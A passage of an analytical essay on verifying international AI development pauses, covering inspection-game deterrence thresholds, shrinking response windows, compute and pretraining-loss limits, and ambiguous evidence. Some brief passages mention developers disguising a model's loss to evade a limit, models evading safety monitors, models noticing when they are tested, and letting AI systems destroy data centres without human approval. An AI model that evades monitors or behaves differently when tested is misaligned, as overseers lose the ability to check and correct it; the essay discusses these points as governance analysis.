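At this level of monitoring, 68% of attempted breakouts would succeed. The threshold only makes a breakout no better than complying, on average, for a government with exactly these payoffs. A government that valued a breakout slightly more, or overestimated its chances, would attempt one and probably succeed. Cutting the success rate to 5% would take nearly eight times as much monitoring.

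The countries also have to be willing to accept the monitoring. Gan sets each country's loss from it at 27 times *m*. A mutual pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will accept monitoring above 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings per month. An agreement can work only if deterrence requires less monitoring than this. Even then, Gan shows only that cooperation is possible, because a country that expects the other to cheat still does better by racing.

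Finally, the country that discovers a breakout must want to respond. If it restarts development, it has a 60% chance of surviving the race and recovering its half of the control, which is worth 2. The expected gain of 1.2 exceeds the combined 0.8 from the extra development cost (0.6) and the extra risk to its survival (0.2 × 1). This partly answers the complaint that governments seldom punish violations, because here the injured country penalizes the violator by acting in its own interest. But the result depends on how dangerous the race is. By the same formula, if the race had more than a 53% chance of ending in catastrophe, the injured country would rather wait and let the violator win, so its threat to restart would not be credible.

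### Why the response window shrinks

The 12-month window comes from a separate part of Gan's model. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the ideas it picks up from the leader. Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the gap each month and at first accounts for 81% of the follower's progress. If the leader halts, the follower has less left to copy as it catches up, and the last part of the gap depends on its own slower research. It therefore takes 12 months to close a six-month gap.

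During the pause, however, both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months but research capacity doubles only every year, because extra chips bring diminishing returns. A follower that starts cheating later therefore has more capacity to cover the same distance.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff from pausing, after monitoring costs |
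|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The required detection probability stays at 32%, but the inspectors have less and less time to achieve it. After 18.9 months, when the window falls below 6.9 months, the pause costs so much to monitor that both countries would rather race, even though neither has cheated and the gap between their AI systems is the same as on the first day. A fixed inspection standard would fail for the same reason. If inspectors promised to find any breakout within ten months, they would be fast enough at the start, but a breakout that began a year later would succeed before they found it.

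How long the agreement stays workable depends heavily on the inputs. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps it workable until month 31.8, close to the end of the three-year pause that Gan considers, while doubling the cost prevents it from starting. If the injured country needs two months to restart its programme, the agreement is workable only until month 10.9. Rivals with similar computing power also have less time. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Some American critics of export controls argue that China will soon match the United States in chips anyway. If they are right, an agreement would be harder to keep.

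Gan's window also measures a temporary lead rather than lasting dominance. A follower that broke out on the first day and met no response would overtake the paused leader after a year. But the leader would restart after three years, as planned, and would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. Gan therefore has to assume that a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because a country could use it before the other recovered.

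### Plan A and the threat to destroy compute

A shrinking window is a serious problem for Plan A because its pause would last five years, from 2035 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is one of the plan's six authors, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he describes four principles. Governments would prohibit rapid progress driven by AI systems that do AI research, require developers to publish their research, let other companies and countries catch up, and make the growth in computing power reversible.

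In response to the fear of a hidden project, Kokotajlo argues that it would be too slow. About 99% of the computing power useful for AI progress is in large data centres, which governments can declare and inspect. By one estimate, a secret Chinese project running smuggled chips under a hydroelectric power station could not keep pace with the open projects. If such a small cluster could reach superintelligence in two years, the declared data centres should be able to do it in months. On this argument, the prize from a hidden cluster is small as long as the open projects stay ahead, although Kokotajlo concedes that such a cluster could become dangerous over decades.

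A country could still misuse its declared data centres. To prevent this, Plan A relies on publishing logs of research activity as it happens, since developers could do a lot in the month between auditors' visits. Forethought doubts that even this would be fast enough. Using the AI Futures Project's own figures, it calculates that computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, with each tenfold increase making a runaway advance about five times faster. An advance that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Under Gan's formula, if the window is 25 times shorter, findings must arrive 25 times as often to give the same chance of detection.

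The AI Futures Project recognised this danger and proposed mutually assured compute destruction as a remedy. New American chips would stop working unless China kept sending them a code, and Chinese chips would depend on the United States in the same way. Each country might also build its new data centres abroad, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the other country could destroy them with less risk of a world war. If the agreement broke down, both sides would lose the computing power they had built since signing it.

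Forethought's main doubt is whether a country would carry out this threat. In nuclear deterrence, a government holds back because it expects retaliation. Here the country that discovers a violation has to strike first, knowing that it will lose its own data centres in return. China would have a further reason to hesitate. Under the plan it would have more than half as much computing power as the United States by 2040, but if both sides destroyed everything new, it would be left with a tenth. The violator might also have copied its model elsewhere before the attack.

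Kokotajlo accepts that the cost would be enormous and thinks it should be, so that countries do not use the threat in trade disputes. He also accepts that a government might back down if a rival's project seemed probably safe, but replies that the world would still have gained several years. This is a reasonable defence of the plan as a whole, but the threat is still weakest against a violator who can make a plausible case for safety. Forethought suggests letting reliable AI systems destroy the data centres without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then wreck much of the world economy.

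Threats of sabotage outside any treaty have a similar weakness. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect them to slow AI progress but not halt it permanently. If projects became resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only missile strikes would remain, and relying on them would be dangerously unstable. Because sabotage only removes the gain, it deters poorly when success would be worth far more than the cost of the project.

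Forethought leans towards limiting the growth of computing power instead and letting software improve slowly. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative, but points out that governments cannot uninvent an algorithm the way they can destroy a data centre. A limit on new chips would clearly appeal to an inspector. In Gan's model the window shrinks only because computing power grows during the pause, so a freeze would stop it shrinking.

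### What happens to the threshold when the prize grows

Gan's breakout payoff of 3.2 is only slightly larger than the 2.5 from complying, and anyone who expects lasting dominance will think 3.2 is far too small. Gan's equations show what happens when the breakout payoff rises. The figures in this table and the other calculations in this subsection use those equations with a response window of 12 months, but they are not Gan's results.

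| Assumption | Payoff from pausing | Payoff from breakout | Detection needed | Findings needed per month | Most the countries will pay for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's example | 2.5 | 3.2 | 32% | 0.032 | 0.056 |
| Only the breakout payoff rises | 2.5 | 32 | 95% | 0.25 | 0.056 |
| Only the breakout payoff rises | 2.5 | 320 | 99.5% | 0.45 | 0.056 |
| Control is worth 40 instead of 4 | 18.7 | 32 | 66% | 0.090 | 0.26 |
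| Control is worth 400 | 180.7 | 320 | 70% | 0.099 | 2.3 |

The objection is correct that if only the breakout payoff rises, the required detection probability approaches 100%. But the required rate of findings grows only with the logarithm of the payoff, because each additional unit of monitoring cuts the remaining chance of a miss by the same fraction. If the payoff rises tenfold, from 32 to 320, the countries need less than twice as much monitoring.

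The countries would not pay for the monitoring, though, because the benefit of the pause is still 1.5, while monitoring would cost each country 6.8 at a breakout payoff of 32 and 12.1 at 320. Cooperation becomes impossible once the breakout payoff exceeds about 3.9, less than a quarter above Gan's starting value. This limit depends on the assumed cost of monitoring, which has no empirical basis. If monitoring cost a ninth as much, the countries could just afford to deter a breakout with a payoff of 320. Kokotajlo puts the initial verification hardware for Plan A at several billion dollars and says it would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre, which is cheap for what is at stake. But Gan counts only resources and leaves out the security risk of letting a rival look inside.

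A harder limit comes from violations that inspectors cannot see. Gan's formula assumes that more monitoring always reduces the chance of a miss. If 5% of breakouts would happen in places that inspectors do not know about, detection can never exceed 95%, and no amount of spending on monitoring will deter a country with a breakout payoff of 32. Deterring a country with a payoff of 320 would require that fewer than one breakout in 200 happen in such places.

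Now suppose control itself becomes more valuable, so that *Z* rises from 4 to 40. The breakout payoff is again 32, but a country that complies also gains, because it still expects half of the control after the pause. The required detection probability is 66%, and the countries can easily afford the monitoring. As *Z* grows further, everything else becomes negligible. A breakout is worth 0.8*Z*, a mutual pause 0.45*Z* and a race 0.3*Z*, so the required detection probability levels off at (0.8 − 0.45)/(0.8 − 0.3), or 70%.

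The threshold therefore depends on how much of the prize a country can expect to receive by complying, and an enormous prize does not by itself raise the threshold to 100%. Plan A ends with several countries having superintelligence, which gives it an advantage here over a permanent ban.

The 70% limit, however, depends on two assumptions. The first is that each country expects half of the control. A country that expected only a tenth would face a threshold approaching 96%, so an agreement might have to promise a weaker country more control than its current strength would win it. The second is that racing is more dangerous than pausing. If the chance of catastrophe were 10% in every case, the required detection probability would be 97% with a *Z* of 40 and would keep rising towards 100%. The only penalty in this model is a race, and a government that dismisses warnings about AI catastrophe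 has little to lose from one.

Fear that the other side is cheating adds to the problem. In Gan's example, a country that waits while its rival breaks out receives 0.6, not much less than the 1.0 from a race. The 0.6 does not affect the deterrence threshold, but it determines how much suspicion an agreement can survive. With a 35% chance of detection, slightly above the threshold, each country prefers to comply if it thinks the chance that the other is cheating is below 21%. If being dominated by a rival were worth −10 instead of 0.6, a suspicion of 1% would be enough to make it cheat too. Raising detection to 49%, the most that the countries would pay for at the start, would then increase the tolerable suspicion only to 6%. So an inspectorate may need to reassure compliant parties as much as deter violators.

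### An infinite prize

Calling the prize infinite does not determine how likely detection must be to deter a violator. If the prize were infinite, a violator would accept any chance of success, however small, and only certain detection could stop it. But the violator would also place infinite value on complying if that left some chance of obtaining the same prize later, and comparing two infinite values gives no answer. For example, the two ways of raising the breakout payoff in Gan's model can both be continued without limit, but one leads to a threshold of 100% and the other to 70%.

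Standard decision theory rules out infinite prizes by assumption. In John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory, if someone prefers dominance to the status quo and the status quo to ruin, some gamble between dominance and ruin must be exactly as good to them as the status quo. A government that placed infinite value on dominance would violate this assumption. It would give up an acceptable status quo for a secret project that had a one-in-a-million chance of dominance and otherwise led to ruin.

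Governments do not seem to place infinite value on dominance. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its monopoly, although some public figures urged it to. Its arsenal was small at first and a war would have brought heavy losses, so this is limited evidence about what a government would do with superintelligence. Still, a government that placed infinite value on dominance would not have been deterred by those losses.

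In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) try to put a limit on the value of the prize. They set the value of continued cooperation at 1. If states valued territory and resources in proportion to their quantity, winning everything would be worth between 2 and 10, depending on the share a state already expected to have. If states cared mainly about keeping what they have, winning would be worth little more than 1. Aarne and Petrie settle on a value of 1.5 or less for winning.

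In their model, discovery of a violation starts an open race, and both losing the race and a catastrophe are worth 0. Violating pays if

(value of winning) × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × (chance that the violator wins) > 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, a violator needs at least a 74% chance of winning to gain from cheating. Aarne and Petrie think that rapid detection could keep the chance of winning well below that. But the required chance falls to 56% if winning is worth 2, and to 11% if it is worth 10. At a value of 10, a country with a 50% chance in an open race would cheat even if its rival discovered the violation immediately.

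Even a bounded prize can be too large for inspections to deter a violation, and the choice of 1.5 rests on a judgement about what states want. But for any finite prize, there is a detection probability below 100% above which complying is the better choice, as long as discovery leaves the violator worse off than compliance would have. The claim that the prize is unbounded is the weakest version of the objection, because expected values would then give a decision-maker no guidance about anything, including whether to sign a treaty.

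### A prize that might be negative

A secret project may destroy the country that builds it. In Aarne and Petrie's model, a high enough chance of catastrophe removes the temptation to cheat, even for a violator that is certain to win. The threshold implied by their inequality is 1 − 1/(value of winning), which is 33% if winning is worth 1.5 and 90% if it is worth 10. (They print it as 1/(value of winning), which agrees with their inequality only when the value is 2.) They add that a violator with a very large lead could use some of that lead to slow down and reduce the danger, so the temptation may return.

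In Gan's example, a lone breakout has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, and the required detection probability is 32%. If the chance of catastrophe were 10%, the required detection probability would rise to 44%, and if it were 30%, the requirement would fall to 12%. If the chance of catastrophe were above 34%, a breakout would be worse than complying even with no chance of detection.

Aarne and Petrie cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers in which the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not that humans would lose control of AI under current racing conditions. Nobody knows which of these estimates is more accurate. They cover different events, and neither is based on observed frequencies, because nobody has built superintelligence.

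Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values of survival and control, and describes the other national values as illustrative. Under the game's assumed risks, the agreement lasts almost 19 months. Gan also tries the risks from the scenario that supplies the paper's account of AI progress, in which racing has an 80% chance of catastrophe and a full three-year pause has a 2.3% chance. At first, a race is so dangerous that the leader would not restart after discovering a breakout, so no monitoring could deter one. After 6.1 months, safety research has made a race survivable enough for the threat to restart to become credible, and the agreement works until month 10.4. Gan then tries a milder scenario in which a race has a 28% chance of catastrophe. The threat is credible from the beginning, but avoiding a race is worth less to both countries, and they stop paying for the monitoring after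 0.1 months, or about three days.

Even the effect of safety research is uncertain. Gan finds that an agreement lasts longer, until month 25.5, if both countries commit to the same verified safety research, because that makes a mutual pause about a third less risky. But the calculation assumes that a breakout or a race would be as dangerous as before, even though researchers would still have their knowledge after the agreement ended. If the same research made every outcome a third less risky, the required detection probability under Gan's formulas would rise from 32% to 43%, and the agreement could not start. This is because a race would be safe enough that neither country would make the sacrifices needed to prevent it.

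Deterrence depends on what the other government believes about the risk, not on the true risk. Those beliefs can change quickly, so learning them may not be enough for an inspector. Kokotajlo's own example of how Plan A might fail is a new American president who favours AI and believes companies that say they have found a safe route to superintelligence. The expected value of a breakout could then go from negative to very large within weeks, with no change in the inspections.

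If even the sign of the prize is unknown, the model cannot be used to calculate how much detection is enough. Reasonable inputs give required detection probabilities anywhere from 0 to more than 99%, and the formula gives an inspector no basis for choosing between them. Planning for the worst case does not solve this, because it requires near-certain detection, which nobody can promise. If the prize is known to be very large, the model still gives a required probability, though it is high and sometimes more than any agreement can achieve.

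How long a follower needs to catch up depends on chips, algorithms and the gap between the two countries, not on what either government would give to win. Estimates of this response window are still rough, but researchers can check them against how quickly developers have caught up with one another in the past. An inspector can therefore ask whether a finding would come in time without knowing what the violation is worth.

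## Whether a violation by an AI developer can be defined and recognised

A timely finding is useful only if it clearly shows a violation. That clarity is built into the inspection game, where the inspected party can only comply or violate. Nuclear inspectors come close to it for the material they check, because they can weigh it. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly the amount a state needs for a first bomb, and that amount will be no less dangerous in ten years.

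Frontier AI has no measure as stable as that. In the autumn of 2026, AI developers and American politicians were discussing how to "pace" AI development (control its speed without stopping it), but Leicht (2026) remarked in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what this would involve. An agreement would need a rule that a developer either keeps or breaks. The rule might limit the computing power used in training, limit what the resulting models can do, or forbid systems with certain traits.

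### A limit on training compute

A compute limit caps the number of additions and multiplications used to train a model. For a standard language model, that number is roughly six times the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) multiplied by the number of tokens (the words and word fragments in the training text). A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 33 trillion tokens therefore needs about 10²⁶ operations. California's SB 53 uses that figure to decide which models count as frontier models.

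An inspector can check such a count against the hardware. If an Nvidia H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in practice, 10²⁶ operations would take about 29,000 chips running for 100 days. A project of that size is hard to hide, so compute is the easiest of the three limits to verify.

The rule has to specify in advance how to count operations, because the same chip does at least twice as many per second with 8-bit numbers as with more precise 16-bit ones. A developer might also train a model in four stages of 3 × 10²⁵ operations, each continuing from the last, and call them four separate runs. SB 53 prevents this by counting later training of the same model toward its total. It is less obvious how to count the operations used when an older model generates training data for a new one. Still, lawyers and engineers could draft rules for all of these cases.

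The more serious difficulty is that the same number of operations can train a more capable model each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that training becomes about six times as efficient each year. According to Epoch AI, a research group, the method places models on a common scale of capability and then separates the improvement due to extra computing power from the improvement due to better software. At that rate, a result that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later.

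| Years from now | Operations needed for the same result | H100 chips needed for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4,800 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 800 |

A legislature could lower the limit each year to keep up, but inspectors would then have to find smaller and smaller projects. The methods in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* are for training runs that use thousands of chips for several months. After two years of progress at this rate, a developer could get the same result from a smaller run than those methods are meant for.

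The conversion is only approximate because many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones (Davidson 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). If a year's improvements gave only a threefold gain at the smaller scale, the same result would still need 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations.

Recent disclosures suggest that the limit of 10²⁶ is already out of date. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, December 2026), states that the company used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said relying on this limit alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Anthropic has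 argued since June for a limit of 10²⁵. If progress is sixfold a year, this tenfold reduction would offset about 15 months of it.

Outsiders did not know any of this before the disclosure. Four days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had objected that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs was about a hundredth of the compute used for leading models and would burden smaller developers (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). Sacks may be right about the largest models, since Anthropic's statement covers most but not all of its releases. But a legislature can't choose a sensible limit if developers keep the relevant figures secret.

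The disclosure also matters for treaties. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called it bad news for plans that rely on monitoring compute. One such plan, Plan A, would publish new algorithms on the assumption that governments were monitoring every cluster large enough to use them. One reply was that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need, and that the most capable models may still need more than 10²⁶ operations. This is fair, but the required amount is falling for those models too.

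Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws on frontier AI mostly assumed that more capable models would come from larger training runs. Companies were then turning to models that reason at length before answering, which improves results without a larger initial training run.

### A limit on capability

Measuring capability directly would avoid the drift in compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (November 2026), proposed pretraining loss as a measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a text. If it gives the correct token a probability of *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. Its pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average loss over a text it has not seen before, and a lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 0.90 corresponds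 to a typical probability of 41% for the correct token, and a loss of 0.69 to 50%.

Pachocki expects major new capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. Under the proposal, developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they had reached a specific safety milestone, such as a better way to monitor what models are doing, but they may not have long to agree. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Going from the loss of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, about 0.876, to 0.70 would take eight years at the old rate and just over one year at the new one.

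Comparing losses between developers is awkward but possible. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), Davidmanheim noted that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a program equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one developer splits the program into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their average losses are 0.90 and 0.69, and only the second seems to have reached the danger zone. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove the difference. The developers would also have to use the same text. OpenAI's figures come from a small sample of its own code. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports a concern that the recent acceleration is partly an artefact of the measurement.

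Kaplan's main objection is that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures Kaplan used. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index. The last column adds an imaginary rule that forbids any loss below 0.89.

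| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score | Legal under the imaginary rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 | Yes |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 | Yes |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 | No |

The rule would have banned GPT-4.5 and permitted o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz similarly observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in pretraining loss, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A low loss shows that a model has at least a certain level of ability, but a model with a high loss may still be capable.

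A limit on loss could also change what developers do. Kaplan expects them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own. According to Lorica's (2026) summary of the argument in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, developers would also use the delay to find better training methods.

Some developers would look for ways to make the loss seem higher. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe the extreme case of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives any token containing a Z a probability of 0, so its loss is infinite, but it may be extremely capable. A subtler change might be enough. If one token in twenty in a sample of code is a semicolon, and a developer makes its model give semicolons a hundredth of their proper probability, the average loss rises by about 0.05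 × ln 100 = 0.23. A model with a true loss of 0.68 then appears to have a loss of 0.91, like GPT-4o. The developer can undo the change whenever it likes. Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and try to bring out hidden abilities, but they admit that it may be unclear what counts as cheating if a developer has a plausible technical reason for training its model differently.

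According to Faisal, Kaplan would replace the single limit with a capability score for the finished model, tests of how well it can evade safety monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures cover more of the danger, but AI's effect on the pace of research has already proved very hard to estimate.

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the announcement with the company's report on its newest model, dated a day earlier. According to that report, the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, because the announcement was based on the company's expectations for future models. But an inspector enforcing a ban at that threshold could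 have cited the announcement as evidence of a violation, or the report as evidence that there was none.

METR examined the same question with Anthropic's cooperation and extensive access to the company, but still couldn't give a simple yes or no. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain. The published version omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to avoid helping competitors.

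### A list of forbidden traits

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with any of a list of "precursor" traits. The list is useful because a ban on finished superintelligence alone might come too late. But the magazine Reason objected in November that the bill would criminalise AI systems already in use.

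If the objection is right, the definition of a violation is clear enough but wrongly drawn, because every leading developer would be in violation on the first day. The government would learn nothing new from an inspection. The prize would also grow, because complying would mean withdrawing existing products. A developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue would risk most of its business by complying. With a penalty of $10 billion, increasing the prize from $1 billion to $50 billion raises the deterrence threshold from 9% to 83%.

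Prosecutors would probably not charge the developers of most of these systems. The rule in practice would then depend on whom they did charge, and developers would have to guess what it was. Narrower wording could exempt today's systems, but many of the relevant traits, such as the ability to speed up AI research, come in degrees. The disagreement over Anthropic's threshold for that ability shows how hard it would be to say when a model had crossed it.

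### When the evidence comes in degrees

An inspector may be unsure whether a violation has happened even when it is well defined. The game theorist Barry O'Neill studied this problem in 1991, in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*. American officials at the time wanted verification systems that gave unambiguous evidence about Soviet compliance. O'Neill replied that inspectors usually get stronger or weaker evidence of a violation, rather than simply detecting it, and have to decide how much is enough for an accusation.

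Each possible cut-off gives a hit rate (the chance of accusing a violator) and a false-alarm rate (the chance of accusing an innocent party). Plotting the two rates against each other for every cut-off produces what O'Neill calls an identification curve. A worthless test gives a diagonal line, because it is equally likely to accuse a violator or an innocent party. A better test gives a higher curve, with more hits for the same rate of false alarms.

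The curve does not settle how likely a particular suspect is to be guilty. That also depends on how common violations were to begin with, through Bayes' rule:

chance of guilt after an alarm = (prior × hit rate) / (prior × hit rate + (1 − prior) × false-alarm rate)

Suppose 2% of developers secretly exceed a compute limit, and inspectors flag 90% of violators and 5% of compliant developers. The chance that a flagged developer is guilty is 0.018/(0.018 + 0.049), or 27%. Now suppose a better system flags 95% of violators and 3% of compliant developers. If developers behaved as before, the chance that a flagged developer is guilty would rise to 39%. But if the better system deters so many of them that only 0.5% still cheat, the chance falls to 14%.

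| Per 10,000 checks | Original system | Better system |
|---|---|---|
| Violators | 200 | 50 |
| Violators caught | 180 | 47 or 48 |
| Violators missed | 20 | 2 or 3 |
| False alarms | 490 | about 299 |
| Chance that an alarm is correct | 27% | 14% |

There are fewer violations, misses and false alarms, but the inspectors are less sure of guilt after an alarm. Someone who judged the two systems by the share of accusations that proved correct would therefore choose the wrong one.

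In O'Neill's own example, the inspected party knows how much it wants to cheat and the inspector does not. Improving the test raises its hit rate from 30% to 76% and lowers its false-alarm rate from 20% to 10%. Cheating falls from 53% to 12%, but the chance of guilt after a suspicious reading also falls, from 63% to 50%. O'Neill measures ambiguity by how close this chance is to 50%, so a suspicious reading from the better test is as ambiguous as possible. A clean reading becomes much more reassuring, because the chance of guilt after one falls from 50% to 3%.

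A better test can lead to slightly more cheating. In a second example, an improved test cuts the rate of false accusations from 24% to 10% while still catching about 46% of violations. Cheating rises from 12.5% to 14.3% because the inspector uses the test more cautiously. Both sides still prefer the improved test because it produces fewer false accusations.

These results create a problem for deterrence. If failing to accuse a violator is four times as bad as accusing an innocent developer, the inspectorate should accuse whenever the chance of guilt is above 20%. It should therefore make an accusation after an alarm from the original compute check, but not after one from the better check. If developers realise that alarms no longer have consequences, more of them will cheat, and the chance of guilt will rise again. In O'Neill's first example, the two sides reach a balance when the inspector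 accuses after about 62% of suspicious readings, chosen at random.

A public authority would find it hard to defend accusing companies by lottery. It would do better to promise a full investigation after every alarm and accuse only if a second check also raises an alarm. If the second check is as accurate as the better system and its errors are independent, two alarms in a row raise the chance of guilt from 14% to 83%. But an unusual but legal workload that caused the first alarm might well cause the second, so the second check should use a different kind of evidence, such as logs instead of power use.

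O'Neill also sorted the twelve Soviet violations that the Reagan administration alleged in 1987 by what was in dispute. Six disputes were about facts, two were about the wording of treaties and two were about both. Better instruments could in principle have settled at least the six about facts. METR found that more access doesn't always help with AI, because people can see the same evidence and still disagree about what it means.

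### A limit that can be revised

Defenders of measurable limits accept most of these criticisms but argue that a limit need not be perfect. Larsen and colleagues think that a limit on pretraining loss would be useful even though developers could game it, provided a reasonable third party acted as judge. Obvious cheating would probably be discovered, and the parties could then improve the rule. On this view, because the limit does not cover reinforcement learning, the parties should add a second limit rather than reject the first. Road speed limits are a precedent, since they are only a rough guide to dangerous driving but drivers know when they are breaking them.

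The analogy with a speed limit fails in one respect, because AI developers can do research that makes a fixed limit less safe. Larsen and colleagues concede that developers under a limit would keep finding better algorithms without using them. A developer that later broke the rule, or stole the algorithms, could then catch up very quickly. The response window in the inspection game therefore shrinks even while everyone complies, as it does in Gan's model when the stock of chips grows. For this reason, Larsen and colleagues would also restrict research on pretraining algorithms.

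Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the share of a company's computing work that goes into making models more capable. Companies would log all their computing work. In the paper's illustration, the capped share falls from 66% to 20%. Dean and Larsen believe thorough audits could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. But someone has to decide whether an experiment is meant to make a model more capable or safer, and many experiments do both, so a developer slightly above 20% could claim that its experiments had been misclassified.

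Revising a limit also takes time and agreement. A company that benefits from a gap in the rule will oppose closing it, and a government might suspect that a rival's proposed revision is aimed at its own developers. The parties could reduce these disputes by agreeing on a schedule at the start, such as dividing a compute limit by six every year unless new efficiency measurements justify a different figure. Developers would also know in advance what will count as a violation.

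*Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that verifying compliance with any limit does not show that the limit achieves its purpose. Suppose that inspectors would find 90% of training runs above a compute limit, but a developer can build an equally dangerous model below it. That developer has no need to break the rule, so the detection probability relevant to deterring it is 0.

O'Neill's identification curve can be used to test how well a limit separates dangerous models from the rest. The parties could fix a limit before the next 40 models appear and have independent testers check each model directly for a dangerous ability, such as evading safety monitors. Suppose 10 of the models have it. If 9 of those 10 are over the limit, along with 3 of the other 30, the limit has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. If 5 of the 10 and 15 of the other 30 are over it, both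 rates are 50%, and the limit identifies dangerous models no better than a coin toss would.

A good result would be convincing only if it held for several developers and still held once they had a reason to stay under the limit. Testers could therefore pay a skilled team to build the most dangerous model it could without exceeding the limit. The history of o3 is close to an unintended experiment of this kind, and pretraining loss failed that test. Repeating the tests every few months would show how fast a limit was going out of date. However, Pachocki expects models to become better at noticing when they are being tested, so the direct tests may miss some dangerous abilities. No test can yet compare a limit with the danger from superintelligence, because there is no superintelligence to measure.

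Governments can define some violations precisely without knowing exactly where the danger begins. A compute limit can trigger duties instead of a ban. For example, a developer planning a training run above 10²⁵ operations would have to declare it, keep its logs and admit auditors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that refusing to cooperate could itself count as a procedural violation. An inspector can usually tell whether a developer declared a run or refused an auditor entry, even if nobody can agree on how dangerous the model is.

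## Whether inspected parties respond to visits and penalties as the model predicts

A government that can tell whether a developer has declared a training run and admitted auditors still needs to know whether visits and fines will make developers do both. The inspection game predicts that violations will stop once the detection probability passes the deterrence threshold. If the inspector cannot commit to a plan, a higher penalty should reduce inspections and leave the violation rate unchanged, which is Tsebelis's result. A party that knows the inspector's timetable should comply on the days of the visits and violate on other days.

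Nobody has tested these predictions on states or AI developers. The experiments have involved factories, workplaces, drivers, market traders, and students playing for small sums.

### Higher penalties in the laboratory

The most direct test of Tsebelis's result took place at the University of Leipzig. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut 2009) and *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker 2009) both report on 196 subjects, so they probably describe the same data. The subjects first earned money in a quiz. Half of them then got the chance to steal, the other half became inspectors, and everyone kept the same role for 30 rounds.

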